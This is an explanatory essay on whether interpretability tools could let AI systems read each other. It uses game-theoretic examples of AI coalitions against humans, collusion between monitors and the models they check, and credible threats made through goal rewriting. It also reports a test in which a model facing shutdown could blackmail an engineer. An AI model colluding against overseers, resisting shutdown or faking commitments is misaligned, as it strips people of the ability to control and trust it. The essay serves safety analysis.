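# Could interpretability make AI systems less safe by letting them read one another?

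## What interpretability is and why it matters who can read an AI

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what an AI system computes internally. It is usually meant to help people check AI systems, for instance to see whether a system that behaves well in a test does so for reasons that will still hold afterward. But an AI system could also use these methods on another AI system, and some writers fear that this would make AI less safe. Broadly, they argue that AIs able to verify one another's intentions could make deals and threats that aren't possible for agents who have to take each other's word, and that these deals would exclude or harm people. Whether they are right depends partly on what the tools can do and partly on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

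### What there is to read

Most current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through a very long series of simple calculations. Each small unit of the network, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative sums into zero. For example, a neuron with inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −1 passes on 0.5. This output is called an activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input. A large language model has billions of weights, sometimes trillions, arranged in layers. When it processes text, each layer produces long lists of activations before the model outputs words.

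A developer picks the training data and the training procedure, but training sets the model's weights, and no one chooses those numbers by hand. So a developer can have a complete copy of a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so for a while people could learn quite a lot about a model by ignoring the numbers and reading only what it wrote. This may work less well in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss more of what such a model does.

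The simplest way to look inside a model is with a probe. A researcher collects the model's activations from cases with known labels, such as writing secure code and writing code with security holes, and trains a small classifier to tell the two apart from the activations alone. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives this example and two reasons to prefer activations to the finished code: they correspond to the model's reasoning, and the model has trouble controlling them. However, a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for.

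Other researchers want to break the whole network into meaningful parts. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something a person can name, and a circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that carries out one step of a computation. Early attempts to treat single neurons as features were discouraging because a neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Most of the field concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they have too few to give each concept its own. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

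Cammarata disputes that conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons can be understood as they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text and found them generally better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata is right, any reader with a network's weights needs less preparation to read it than people assumed.

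The most recent tools turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses three copies of one language model. The first stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the third learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average of $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, the squared distance between the original list of numbers $h$ and the rebuilt list $\hat{h}$. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

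That score doesn't require the text to be true or to make sense to a person. The researchers get readable text by first training both copies on ordinary summaries, but the results can still contain invented details. Even so, the text seems to reflect something real. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the tool's text for the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The team then rewrote the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the ending about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

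The reader in this method is itself a language model, and it starts out as a copy of the system it reads. That matters more than the rhymes for the question of AIs reading AIs.

### Who does the reading

The developer is in the best position to read a model because it holds the weights, so it can record any activation, and it can check findings against the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same tool, describes how the company used it before releasing models. In one simulated test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs the model did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being in a test, but the tool's text for its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The tool found signs of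 such suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Interpretability is meant to reveal facts like this, which the outputs alone did not show.

An outside human, such as an academic or a government tester, can do as much as the developer allows. Outsiders can do a lot with open models, whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic has released its training code and finished readers for several of these models. With a closed model, an outsider without special access has only the outputs and whatever else the developer chooses to share.

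People also hand this work to AIs because there is far too much of it to do themselves. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says it is typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. AIs have begun to use interpretability tools for this too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI auditor to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the activation-to-text tool and in under 3% without it.

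An AI might also read another AI to further its own goals, including goals its owner gave it. For example, a purchasing agent for one company might bargain with another company's sales agent. Both serve their owners faithfully, and each would benefit from knowing the worst price the other would accept. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make the general point that aligning every AI with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. An AI with aims nobody gave it is more alarming, and most of the writers who worry about mutual reading have that case in mind.

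An AI auditing another AI and an AI bargaining with one might use the same tool. The auditor reports what it learns to the people responsible for the inspected AI, while the bargainer uses it in dealings between the two AIs. An AI can also move from one role to the other. Anthropic lists collusion between the monitor and the AI it watches as one way monitoring could break down, since a colluding monitor would fail in exactly the episodes where the other AI misbehaves.

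### Reading code, reading weights, and hearing a report

Much of the theory about agents that read each other assumes they read source code, the text a programmer writes. A reader can go through a short program line by line and sometimes prove what it will do against a given opponent.

A language model's source code is a generic recipe for multiplying and adding, and two models that run identical code can behave quite differently because their weights differ. The weights determine how the model responds to any input, apart from some deliberate randomness in picking words, but nobody can read them directly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who compare the task to turning a compiled program, which only a machine can use, back into source code that people can follow. So a proof about two programs that see each other's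 code does not carry over to two language models that have each other's weights. Interpretability would first have to make those weights readable.

Anyone who has an AI's weights can also run a copy, put it in a situation of interest and watch what it does, without using interpretability. This predicts the AI's behaviour in the situations tested but gives little information about its behaviour in others.

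A weaker form of access is a secondhand report, in which someone runs a tool on a model and passes on the result. The recipient has to trust the tool, the person or AI that ran it, and the assurance that the model examined is the one actually running. (Technical evidence that it is the same model is called attestation.) Two AIs from rival companies would probably start with this kind of access, since neither company is likely to hand over its weights.

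Mutual transparency means that each of several agents can inspect how the others decide. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents in practice often have less access than this. One agent may be able to question another without seeing inside it, or may know only that both belong to the same model family. Partial transparency means that an agent learns something, but not everything, about how another decides, and it covers nearly every realistic case.

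### The game theory that the argument needs

The standard example of why it might matter to see how another agent decides is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Duclaux and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

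If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is one point better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 0, although both would have preferred the 2 they would have got by cooperating. Mutual defection is this game's only Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short: a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

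Talking beforehand does not help. A can promise to cooperate, but it would still get one point more by defecting, and B knows it. A commitment, a step by which an agent binds its own later choice, would help. Suppose A could bind itself to do whatever B does. B would then get 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so B would cooperate, and so would A. But this works only if the commitment is credible, which means that B can tell that it binds A. Humans make commitments credible with contracts, courts and deposits. An AI that could show another AI how it decides might not need any of those. A branch of game theory, built around an idea called program equilibrium, studies programs that make credible commitments by reading each other's code.

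"Cooperate" is the name of a move in a game and doesn't imply that the move is good. Duclaux and colleagues have in mind AIs whose job is to check or challenge one another on behalf of people. For these AIs, cooperating means keeping quiet about the other's misconduct, and defecting means reporting it. The temptation to defect therefore protects the people in charge, and a device that lets both AIs escape the dilemma removes that protection.

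Commitment can also make a threat credible. Carrying out a threat usually harms the agent that made it, so an agent that can still back down is often bluffing. It can show that it isn't by proving that it has bound itself to follow through.

The last idea is private information, meaning facts about an agent's strength, aims or resolve that the other side cannot observe. It can cause fights that neither side wants. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and A has a 70% chance of winning. A then expects 60 from fighting (70 minus 10) and B expects 20, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 60 and 80. If B wrongly puts A's chance at 40%, however, B expects 50 from fighting and will not settle for less. That leaves at most 50 for A, so A would rather fight. A can claim to be strong, but a weak A would make the same claim. If B could observe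 A's actual strength, the two could settle.

### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, divide what can go wrong among several AIs into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people did not want it, such as in a market where firms are supposed to compete.

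The harms that people fear from AIs reading each other are mostly forms of conflict or collusion. Collusion could range from a monitor covering for the system it watches to a coalition of AIs against humans. Conflict includes stronger threats and incompatible commitments, where two agents bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met and end up in a fight neither wanted. Interpretability tools look most harmless in cases of miscoordination, because agents that share a goal have little reason to misuse what they learn about each other.

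Under the heading of commitment and trust, Hammond and colleagues list both "mutual simulation and transparency" and ways of limiting AIs' power to commit as research directions that might reduce risk. Both make sense, because hidden facts and empty promises cause much conflict but also make collusion hard to sustain. A tool that removes them would therefore reduce conflict but also make collusion easier. The taxonomy does not establish how large either effect would be.

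Soares (2023) argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that understanding AI systems better could also help people build more powerful ones, so researchers may have to keep some findings private. This better-known worry about interpretability concerns what human developers learn, and it would apply even if no AI ever inspected another.

### The four positions

Some writers argue that AIs able to read each other could form a trusting coalition that humans cannot join, and could use it to take control. Others expect trouble among the AIs, because an agent that can prove it is committed to carrying out a threat can make threats that work, and because two agents that commit too early may make commitments that conflict. A third group disagrees with both and argues that mutual transparency prevents conflict by removing the private information and mistrust that make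 agents fight when they could have settled. Sceptics think interpretability tools would change little between AIs, either because the tools reveal too little or because AIs would have other ways to predict and trust each other.

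## The argument that AIs able to read each other could unite against humans

The fear of an AI coalition grew out of the idea that law could protect humans living among AIs. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their new neighbours to respect their property, and they can manage without sharing the neighbours' values. Hanson thought that if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people, humans could live comfortably on what they own.

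It isn't obvious why the robots would obey that law once people had nothing to offer them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that, at first glance, a powerful AI would take a person's property whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything the person would produce with it. If AIs did every job better and more cheaply than people, that could be true of nearly everything people own.

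### Why the members of a coalition would fear each other

The usual answer is that theft on this scale would make everyone, including the thieves, afraid of losing their own property. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They have the votes to change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone would then fear that "he may be next", and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP, Assadi says that Russian industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. Russia was also in a civil war at the time, so the confiscations can't account for the whole fall.

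Suppose that several AIs with different aims could jointly seize everything humans own. They could promise one another that this seizure would be the last, but nobody could enforce the promise. Once humans had nothing left, the weakest AI would become a target for the same reasons humans had. Revolutionaries have turned on one another in this way. In 1794, former allies sent Danton and then Robespierre to the guillotine within four months. An AI that expects something similar may do better by leaving everyone's property alone and competing in the market, as companies do. The AIs' distrust of one another would then protect humans, even if none of the AIs cared about humans.

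The argument for an AI coalition starts from all of this and adds that AIs might be able to get rid of the distrust. Before the seizure, each member could rewrite itself so that it would never want to turn on another member, and the others could inspect the result before going ahead. Humans could not join on these terms, because nobody can inspect a human brain to check what its owner will want after the seizure, let alone rewrite it. Humans also need Earth to stay habitable, which may not suit the AIs, so they would have to give something up to include even a trustworthy human.

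The danger depends on who learns to read AIs, and when. In the best case, people master interpretability before anyone builds an AI strong enough to take over. In the worst case, people never master it but powerful AIs do, and the AIs make binding agreements with one another that people can't check. If people can't reach the best case, it might be safer to make AIs hard for anyone to read, including other AIs.

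People can already use current interpretability tools, but the ones that turn activations into sentences are language models, so progress may give humans and AIs the same ability at about the same time. People who rely on an AI to detect whether other AIs are uniting against humans also have to trust that it hasn't joined them.

### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on trust. Suppose that peace pays each AI 10. Joining a seizure pays 15 if the coalition holds together afterwards and 0 if it turns on the member. If the coalition holds with probability $p$, joining pays $15p$ on average, so joining beats peace only if

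$$15p > 10, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If an AI has one possible partner, and half of all such partners would betray it, then without further information $p$ is 50%, the expected value of joining is 7.5, and the AI keeps the peace. Suppose it then gets an inspection tool that passes 90% of loyal AIs and 20% of disloyal ones. Out of 100 possible partners, 45 loyal and 10 disloyal ones would pass. A partner that passes is therefore loyal with probability 45/55, or 82%, which raises the expected value of joining to 12.3, so the AI now joins even though its aims haven't changed.

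The table shows variations of the example. The cases with several partners are based on the assumptions that the partners' loyalties are independent and that one disloyal partner is enough to break the coalition.

| Situation | Chance that the coalition holds | Average payoff from joining (peace pays 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One partner, no inspection | 50% | 7.5 |
| One partner, which passed | 82% | 12.3 |
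| Two partners, both of which passed | 67% | 10.04 |
| Three partners, all of which passed | 55% | 8.2 |
| One partner, which passed, but disloyal AIs pass half the time | 64% | 9.6 |
| One partner, which passed, but 30% of loyal AIs change their minds after the victory | 57% | 8.6 |

A tool that is reliable enough for a pair of AIs is too unreliable for a group of four. With ten partners, an AI would need to be about 96% sure of each. This is somewhat reassuring if defeating humanity takes a large coalition of different AIs, but not if the partners are copies of one model. The copies' loyalties would be far from independent, so inspecting one would tell the AI a lot about the rest.

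Disloyal AIs would also try to look loyal, and if half of them succeed, even the alliance between the pair fails. The last row shows why the argument requires AIs to be able to rewrite each other as well as read each other. An inspection shows what a partner wants now, but the partner would betray the alliance later, after its situation has changed.

### Merging instead of trusting

AIs might avoid the problem of trusting a partner by merging into one. *trade or merge?*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some deals, because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to keep making sure that the merged company's managers act in its interest. Dai pointed out that two AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third AI that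 pursues a weighted average of their goals and handing over everything they own to it.

In symbols, let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the two AIs' utility functions, which give each outcome a number according to how much the AI wants it. The new AI would maximise

$$U = wU_A + (1-w)U_B,$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the two agree on. They would need to verify only the new AI, and only while they were building it. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Since each merger would save costs, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily end up as a single agent.

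The two AIs would still have to agree on the weight. Suppose A wants telescopes, B wants bridges, and a load of steel makes three telescopes or one bridge. Each load then adds $3w$ to the total if it goes into telescopes and $1-w$ if it goes into a bridge. The merged AI would build only telescopes if the weights were equal, leaving B with nothing, and only bridges if $w$ were below a quarter. To get some of each, the AIs would have to agree on how to split the steel or on a more complicated joint goal. So merging could spare them from having to enforce a deal, but they would still have to negotiate one.

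Dai argued against Hanson's hope in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the laws that happen to protect people. To the extent that AIs will have this ability, Dai argued, working to preserve human legal institutions would probably be futile. Dai also argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could probably not merge with an AI that doesn't, since the second would be handing its assets to something humans can switch off. If merging is a big advantage, safe AIs would be at a disadvantage, and their developers would be under pressure to make them less obedient.

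Assadi told AXRP that people talk about merging because it sounds cool, and saw no obvious use for it. But Assadi was thinking of combining two minds into one, for instance by averaging the weights of two networks. Dai's proposal doesn't require that, because the two AIs could train the new one from scratch.

Another of Assadi's objections is stronger. It concerns "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it, which are similar to Dai's third AI. One party could secretly build in a back door that a less sophisticated party might not be able to find. Dai points out that the parties can watch the construction, but this helps less than it seems to, at least if the new AI is a neural network. They would still have to read it after training to know its goals, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

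### AIs that people set to check each other

One version of the coalition argument challenges the hope of controlling very capable AIs by having AIs with different goals watch one another. Suppose people ask one AI to design a complicated machine and another to check the design for hidden dangers. The designer could bind itself to share whatever it gains with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. It would not need to know what the checker wants, because resources are useful for almost any goal. If the checker can verify this commitment and the people can't, the checker has a reason to approve the design and side with the designer against them.

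By the same reasoning, twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) would settle into an arrangement in which they cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. This could happen even if their goals differed, as long as each gained from the arrangement and could tell that the others would stick to it.

In this version, AIs might be able to form a coalition by reasoning well about what code the other is likely to be running, without having that code. If so, keeping every model's weights secret and stopping all interpretability research would not prevent the coalition. This makes the claim more alarming about AI in general, but a weaker reason to worry about interpretability in particular. The proofs that some programs can cooperate by reading each other's code don't settle whether AIs could form such a coalition, because they don't carry over to trained networks.

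Conspiring AIs would also risk being reported by another AI. An AI designer can expect humans to stop using it if they catch it cheating, and the first AI to report the plot might be the only one they keep. With twenty AIs, a single honest one is enough to expose the plot. The conspirators could try to approach only AIs that they know will stay silent, but they would need good information about those AIs before revealing anything to them and before the AIs had agreed to an inspection. AIs would also be less tempted to report the plot if they doubted that humans would reward them for it.

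### Whether trained networks have goals to merge

Merging requires each AI to have goals that are separate enough from the rest of it to combine with another AI's, and a trained network may not have such goals. Defenders of the idea reply that the AIs could find the part of each network that judges outcomes and train a new AI on the average of the two judgments, without writing their goals down as a formula.

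But an AI may have no distinct part that holds its values. Assadi told AXRP that neither an AI nor a human brain keeps its values in a separate file, and expects AIs' values to drift over time for that reason. Drift would be a problem for any coalition, merged or not, because a partner's values could change after it was inspected. The members would have to keep inspecting each other, or stop one another from learning anything that changed their aims.

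Defenders also reply more generally that developers can try out many more kinds of minds than biological evolution did. Some of those minds will be much better at cooperating, and their advantage would make them more common over time. That could happen, but the argument assumes that an AI's goals can be made easy to separate without much loss of ability, and that cooperators do better than cheats. Evolution has produced plenty of animals that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. An AI might find cheating easier than a person does, since it could avoid punishment by copying itself elsewhere.

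Assadi doubts that sharing code or weights would help AIs much, since neural networks are "opaque even to themselves", and adds that human brains can be scanned too. This comparison seems to overstate how well human brains can be read. In the AXRP interview, Filan said that AI interpretability was in better shape than human neuroscience, and Assadi agreed. AIs could also share a kind of record that no human can. Filan pointed out that developers can log an AI's training data and settings, and that this history would help AIs tell whether they were identical.

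AIs are easier to read than human brains, but they are still hard to read. In the test described earlier, an AI auditor with the newest tool identified a hidden motive in at most 15% of its attempts. Suppose an AI in the illustration caught only 15% of disloyal partners and passed every loyal one. A partner that passed would then have a 54% chance of being loyal, joining would be worth 8.1, and the AI would keep the peace. The comparison is rough, because naming a motive that researchers have hidden is probably harder than deciding whether a partner is loyal. But it suggests that tools like this one would have to improve a great deal before they could hold a coalition together.

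### Whether people would see it coming

If AIs gradually get better at coordinating, people should see the early stages. AIs might fix prices or cover for each other's mistakes long before any group of them could seize control of everything, and people could respond by limiting what AIs can do together. Some people who expect this gradual path also think AIs will probably be running most things by the time they coordinate flawlessly, so humans will never face a perfectly united coalition while still in charge. That is reassuring only if the AIs in charge are on humanity's side.

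Even if coordination improves gradually, behaviour may change suddenly. In the illustration, trust could rise from 50% to 66% without any AI joining a seizure, and the next small increase would make joining the better choice. Smaller schemes probably have lower thresholds, so some warning is likely, but people who wait for a small uprising before worrying about a large one could wait too long.

Assadi also expects a gradual transition, and thinks it would protect people in a different way, because AIs that develop inside human companies and markets would come to depend on human property law. Assadi's review of past conquests suggests that a society is most likely to lose everything it owns when it suddenly meets a separate, much more powerful one, as happened when the British arrived in Tasmania. Within a shared legal system, even parties as unequal as Amazon and a man selling ice cream on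 the beach mostly leave each other alone.

Some of the history is less comforting. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States government and took up modern farming, as American policy encouraged them to, but the government still took their land. Assadi blames racist ideology and a government too weak to keep settlers out, and notes that this later hurt Americans, because other tribes found their offers hard to take seriously. The prospect of losing that trust did not stop them. A coalition can also shut others out without being harmonious. The European powers were rivals and often enemies, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves.

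Weaker AIs might protect humans better than law does. Assadi suggested on AXRP that if stronger AIs seized human property, weaker ones would see it as a warning, since newer AIs will one day make them obsolete too. Filan imagined a world in which the most capable AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the most capable AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might go on strike. Filan objected that the most capable AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on their computers, whereas human conquerors can't fill the land they take with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first.

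Mutual reading could change this standoff, because the strongest AIs could show the others that they had bound themselves to take power only from humans. This works only if the weaker AIs can understand what they read. An AI too simple to check a stronger one is in much the same position as a human and has the same reason to object to the seizure. A coalition that depends on inspection may therefore be limited to AIs of similar ability.

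### Coalitions that include humans

Assadi asks why AIs would side together against humans, when each side could include both. One possible reason is the law. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game-theoretic models to argue that current law would probably trap humans and AIs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which they expect to lead to many small trades that benefit both sides and give each something to lose from a fight. Assadi makes a similar proposal but does not assume, as they do, that AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi also warns that denying AIs any rights would give them a reason to unite as AIs.

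In the illustration, such rights would raise the value of peace. If peace were worth 12 instead of 10, an AI would join a coalition only if the chance of it holding were above 80%, up from 67%. With one partner that had passed inspection, that chance would be 82%, just enough for the AI to join, but with two such partners it would be too low.

Rights would not make humans easier to read, though, and humans would still be risky partners because they can't show what they will do after a victory. AIs might get around this by simulating people. Assadi told AXRP that it would be very useful to simulate a potential business partner in a thousand scenarios to check for fraud, and thought that training an AI on human data might make this possible. Filan expected simulating an AI to remain much cheaper than simulating a human. Assadi answered that the difference in cost might be a reason not to employ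 humans, but not enough reason to exclude them from deals altogether when so much property is at stake.

Simulation would let AIs judge humans, but it wouldn't help humans judge AIs, which they would also have to do to choose sides sensibly. An AI that meant to betray them would behave well until it no longer had to, so people would need working interpretability tools to tell it apart from an ally.

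## The argument that readable AIs would make worse threats and clash over commitments

AIs that could prove their loyalty to one another could also prove that they would carry out a threat. Some writers therefore worry less about AIs uniting than about AIs forcing concessions from one another or ending up in fights that none of them wanted. The argument builds on older work about human bargaining.

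### Why a commitment has to be visible

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is the limit does little, because any buyer would say so. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party and lose $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying even a dollar more would then cost $21,001 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. If the seller knows about the bet, the only choices are to take $16,000 or keep the house. Otherwise the seller will hold out for more, and the buyer will have given up flexibility without gaining anything.

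Such devices tend to have loopholes. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, for example. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and imagined a society where everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides in that society know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. AIs that could read each other reliably would be in nearly the same position.

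Threats need visible commitment too. For example, a driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way would gain by visibly losing the ability to swerve. Schelling noted that people can also make a threat believable by pretending to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage, but this is easiest for people who really are vengeful.

Human threats also tend to leave the threatener a way out. Once a threat has failed, neither side wants it carried out, and the threatener can often interpret the original wording so that they don't have to act. But a target who spots this loophole beforehand will take the threat less seriously, so the threatener has a reason to close it. An AI that could rewrite its own goals and show the target the result might be able to close it completely.

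### Rewriting a goal and showing it

An AI usually has good reason to keep its goals as they are. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, will judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, and it would probably make fewer if it wanted something else. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, lists three exceptions and credits the most interesting one to Carl Shulman. An AI could add a desire for retribution to its goals, even when retaliating would harm its own interests, and then reveal the change. Anyone who could see that the desire was real would hesitate to attack it.

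Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, extend the idea to promises, negotiation and blackmail. (AGI means artificial general intelligence, an AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's.) They give three conditions that probably account for most cases in which an AI would want to change its goals:

1. The AI expects to do better, as measured by its old goals, if it makes the change.
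2. The AI cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can observe its goals at least partially.

The first condition can hold when other agents respond to the AI's goals themselves. Without such agents, the AI could apparently just behave in whatever way best served its old goals and leave those goals alone. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a scanner that reads goals, who will destroy everything the AI values unless it changes its goals, so changing only its behaviour would not be enough.

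Interpretability matters because of the third condition. If nobody can learn anything about an AI's goals, the AI gains nothing by rewriting them to influence others. But partial transparency could be enough. A tool that revealed only whether an AI was vengeful would make the AI's threats of revenge more credible, even if nothing else about the AI could be read.

The same change to an AI's goals can make both its promises and its threats credible. Miller and colleagues describe an AI dealing with a person, Alice, who can be nice or mean to it. The AI would like to promise to reward niceness or threaten to punish meanness. Alice has no reason to believe either at first, but if the AI visibly makes itself hate breaking its word, she has reason to believe both. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, which tries to classify the ways advanced AIs could bind themselves, also notes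 that credible commitments and general transparency can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone and can make threats more efficient.

People get by without such tools partly because they want to keep a good reputation. Miller and colleagues argue that reputation would restrain a self-modifying AI less, because an AI that had broken a promise could win back trust by visibly changing its goals again. They also expect AIs to face pressure to make themselves honest, because an AI that was known to be able to do so but declined would look as if it planned to lie.

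An AI might still prefer to keep some secrets. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker can't tell which, it will only raid the surrounding fields. But if the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will take silence as proof of weakness and destroy the castle. An AI in this position would want to show its commitments and hide its weaknesses, but interpretability tools may not let it choose what to reveal, and a tool that exposed everything would also expose its bluffs.

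An AI that faces threats could also rewrite itself to hate giving in to blackmail. If it showed potential blackmailers that it had done so, they would probably leave it alone. But Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is hard to define. Refusing to accept less than $80 when splitting $100 with someone seems close to blackmail, but insisting on $50 does not, and neither does withholding a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An AI that defined blackmail wrongly might refuse ordinary deals or fight over them.

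These changes could also destroy the goals that people gave an AI, such as caring about people. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, and to earn each other's trust, both adopt the goal of making some of each. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they come to share its tastes. By their new goals, the extra thumbtacks from working together are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first AI now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each change seemed sensible at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that when it made the first change, it should also have made itself unwilling to accept any later change that was bad by its original goal.

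All of this assumes that the proof is hard to fake. An AI would serve its old goals even better by only appearing to change them. It could hide a virus near its code before changing its goals, and the virus would later restore the old ones. It could also prepare something outside itself to reverse the change, like a driver who throws away the steering wheel in full view while a friend waits nearby with a spare. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* similarly argues that even a complete inspection of an AI's internal structure would not show whether the AI had secretly altered something in its environment beforehand. Interpretability could therefore provide only part of the proof.

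### Why better proof could mean more conflict

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton warns that small improvements in commitment and disclosure could increase the losses from some causes of conflict, including private information, even though perfect commitment and disclosure might remove those causes. For instance, agents whose commitments became more credible might commit to carrying out threats more often, which could raise total losses from conflict.

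Clifton supports this claim with a footnote referring to internal game-theoretic modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs. The footnote doesn't include the model, so readers can't see its assumptions. An illustration with invented numbers can show how the effect might arise, but not how common it would be.

Suppose an AI threatens another AI and demands something worth 4 units to each. Carrying out the threat would do 10 units of harm to the target and 5 to the threatener. Among possible targets, 20% never yield to threats, and the rest yield if they believe the threat.

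If nobody can see commitments, targets have no reason to believe the threat, so they all refuse. A threatener that had committed to carrying out its threat would then lose 5, so nobody threatens and nobody loses anything.

Now suppose that targets can read the threatener but it can't read them. It gains 4 from the 80% of targets that yield and loses 5 on the 20% that refuse, so threatening a random target is worth

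$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 5 = 2.2$$

on average, and the threats begin. When a target yields, one AI gains what the other loses. When a target refuses, the two lose 15 between them (10 plus 5), so the expected joint loss is $0.2 \times 15 = 3$. Making one side readable has turned a peaceful situation into one where a fifth of all threats end in a fight.

If the threatener can read the targets as well, it leaves the refusers alone, because it would only lose 5 by threatening them. The joint loss falls back to 0, but each target that would yield still loses 4. Those targets would do better as visible refusers, and if they all became refusers, the threats would stop.

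However, stubborn targets deter threats only when there are enough of them. If the threatener can't tell which targets will refuse, it gains on average from making threats as long as fewer than 4/9 of the targets (about 44%) are refusers. If the share of refusers rises from 20% to 40%, the threats continue and the expected joint loss doubles from 3 to 6.

The proof may also be unreliable. In the next version of the illustration, the threatener has to bind itself before it knows whether its proof will convince the target, and any target that isn't convinced refuses. As before, 20% of targets refuse even if convinced, and the threatener can't tell which ones.

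| Chance that the proof convinces a target | Average gain from threatening | Expected joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.68 | 0, since nobody threatens |
| 70% | 0.04 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 1.48 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 2.20 | 3.0 |

Between 60% and 70%, the proof becomes just good enough to make threats worthwhile, but it still fails so often that many threats end in a fight. Further improvement reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. In this example, the loss disappears only if the threatener can also read its targets, so it matters a great deal whether AIs can show their own commitments before they can read others' resolve.

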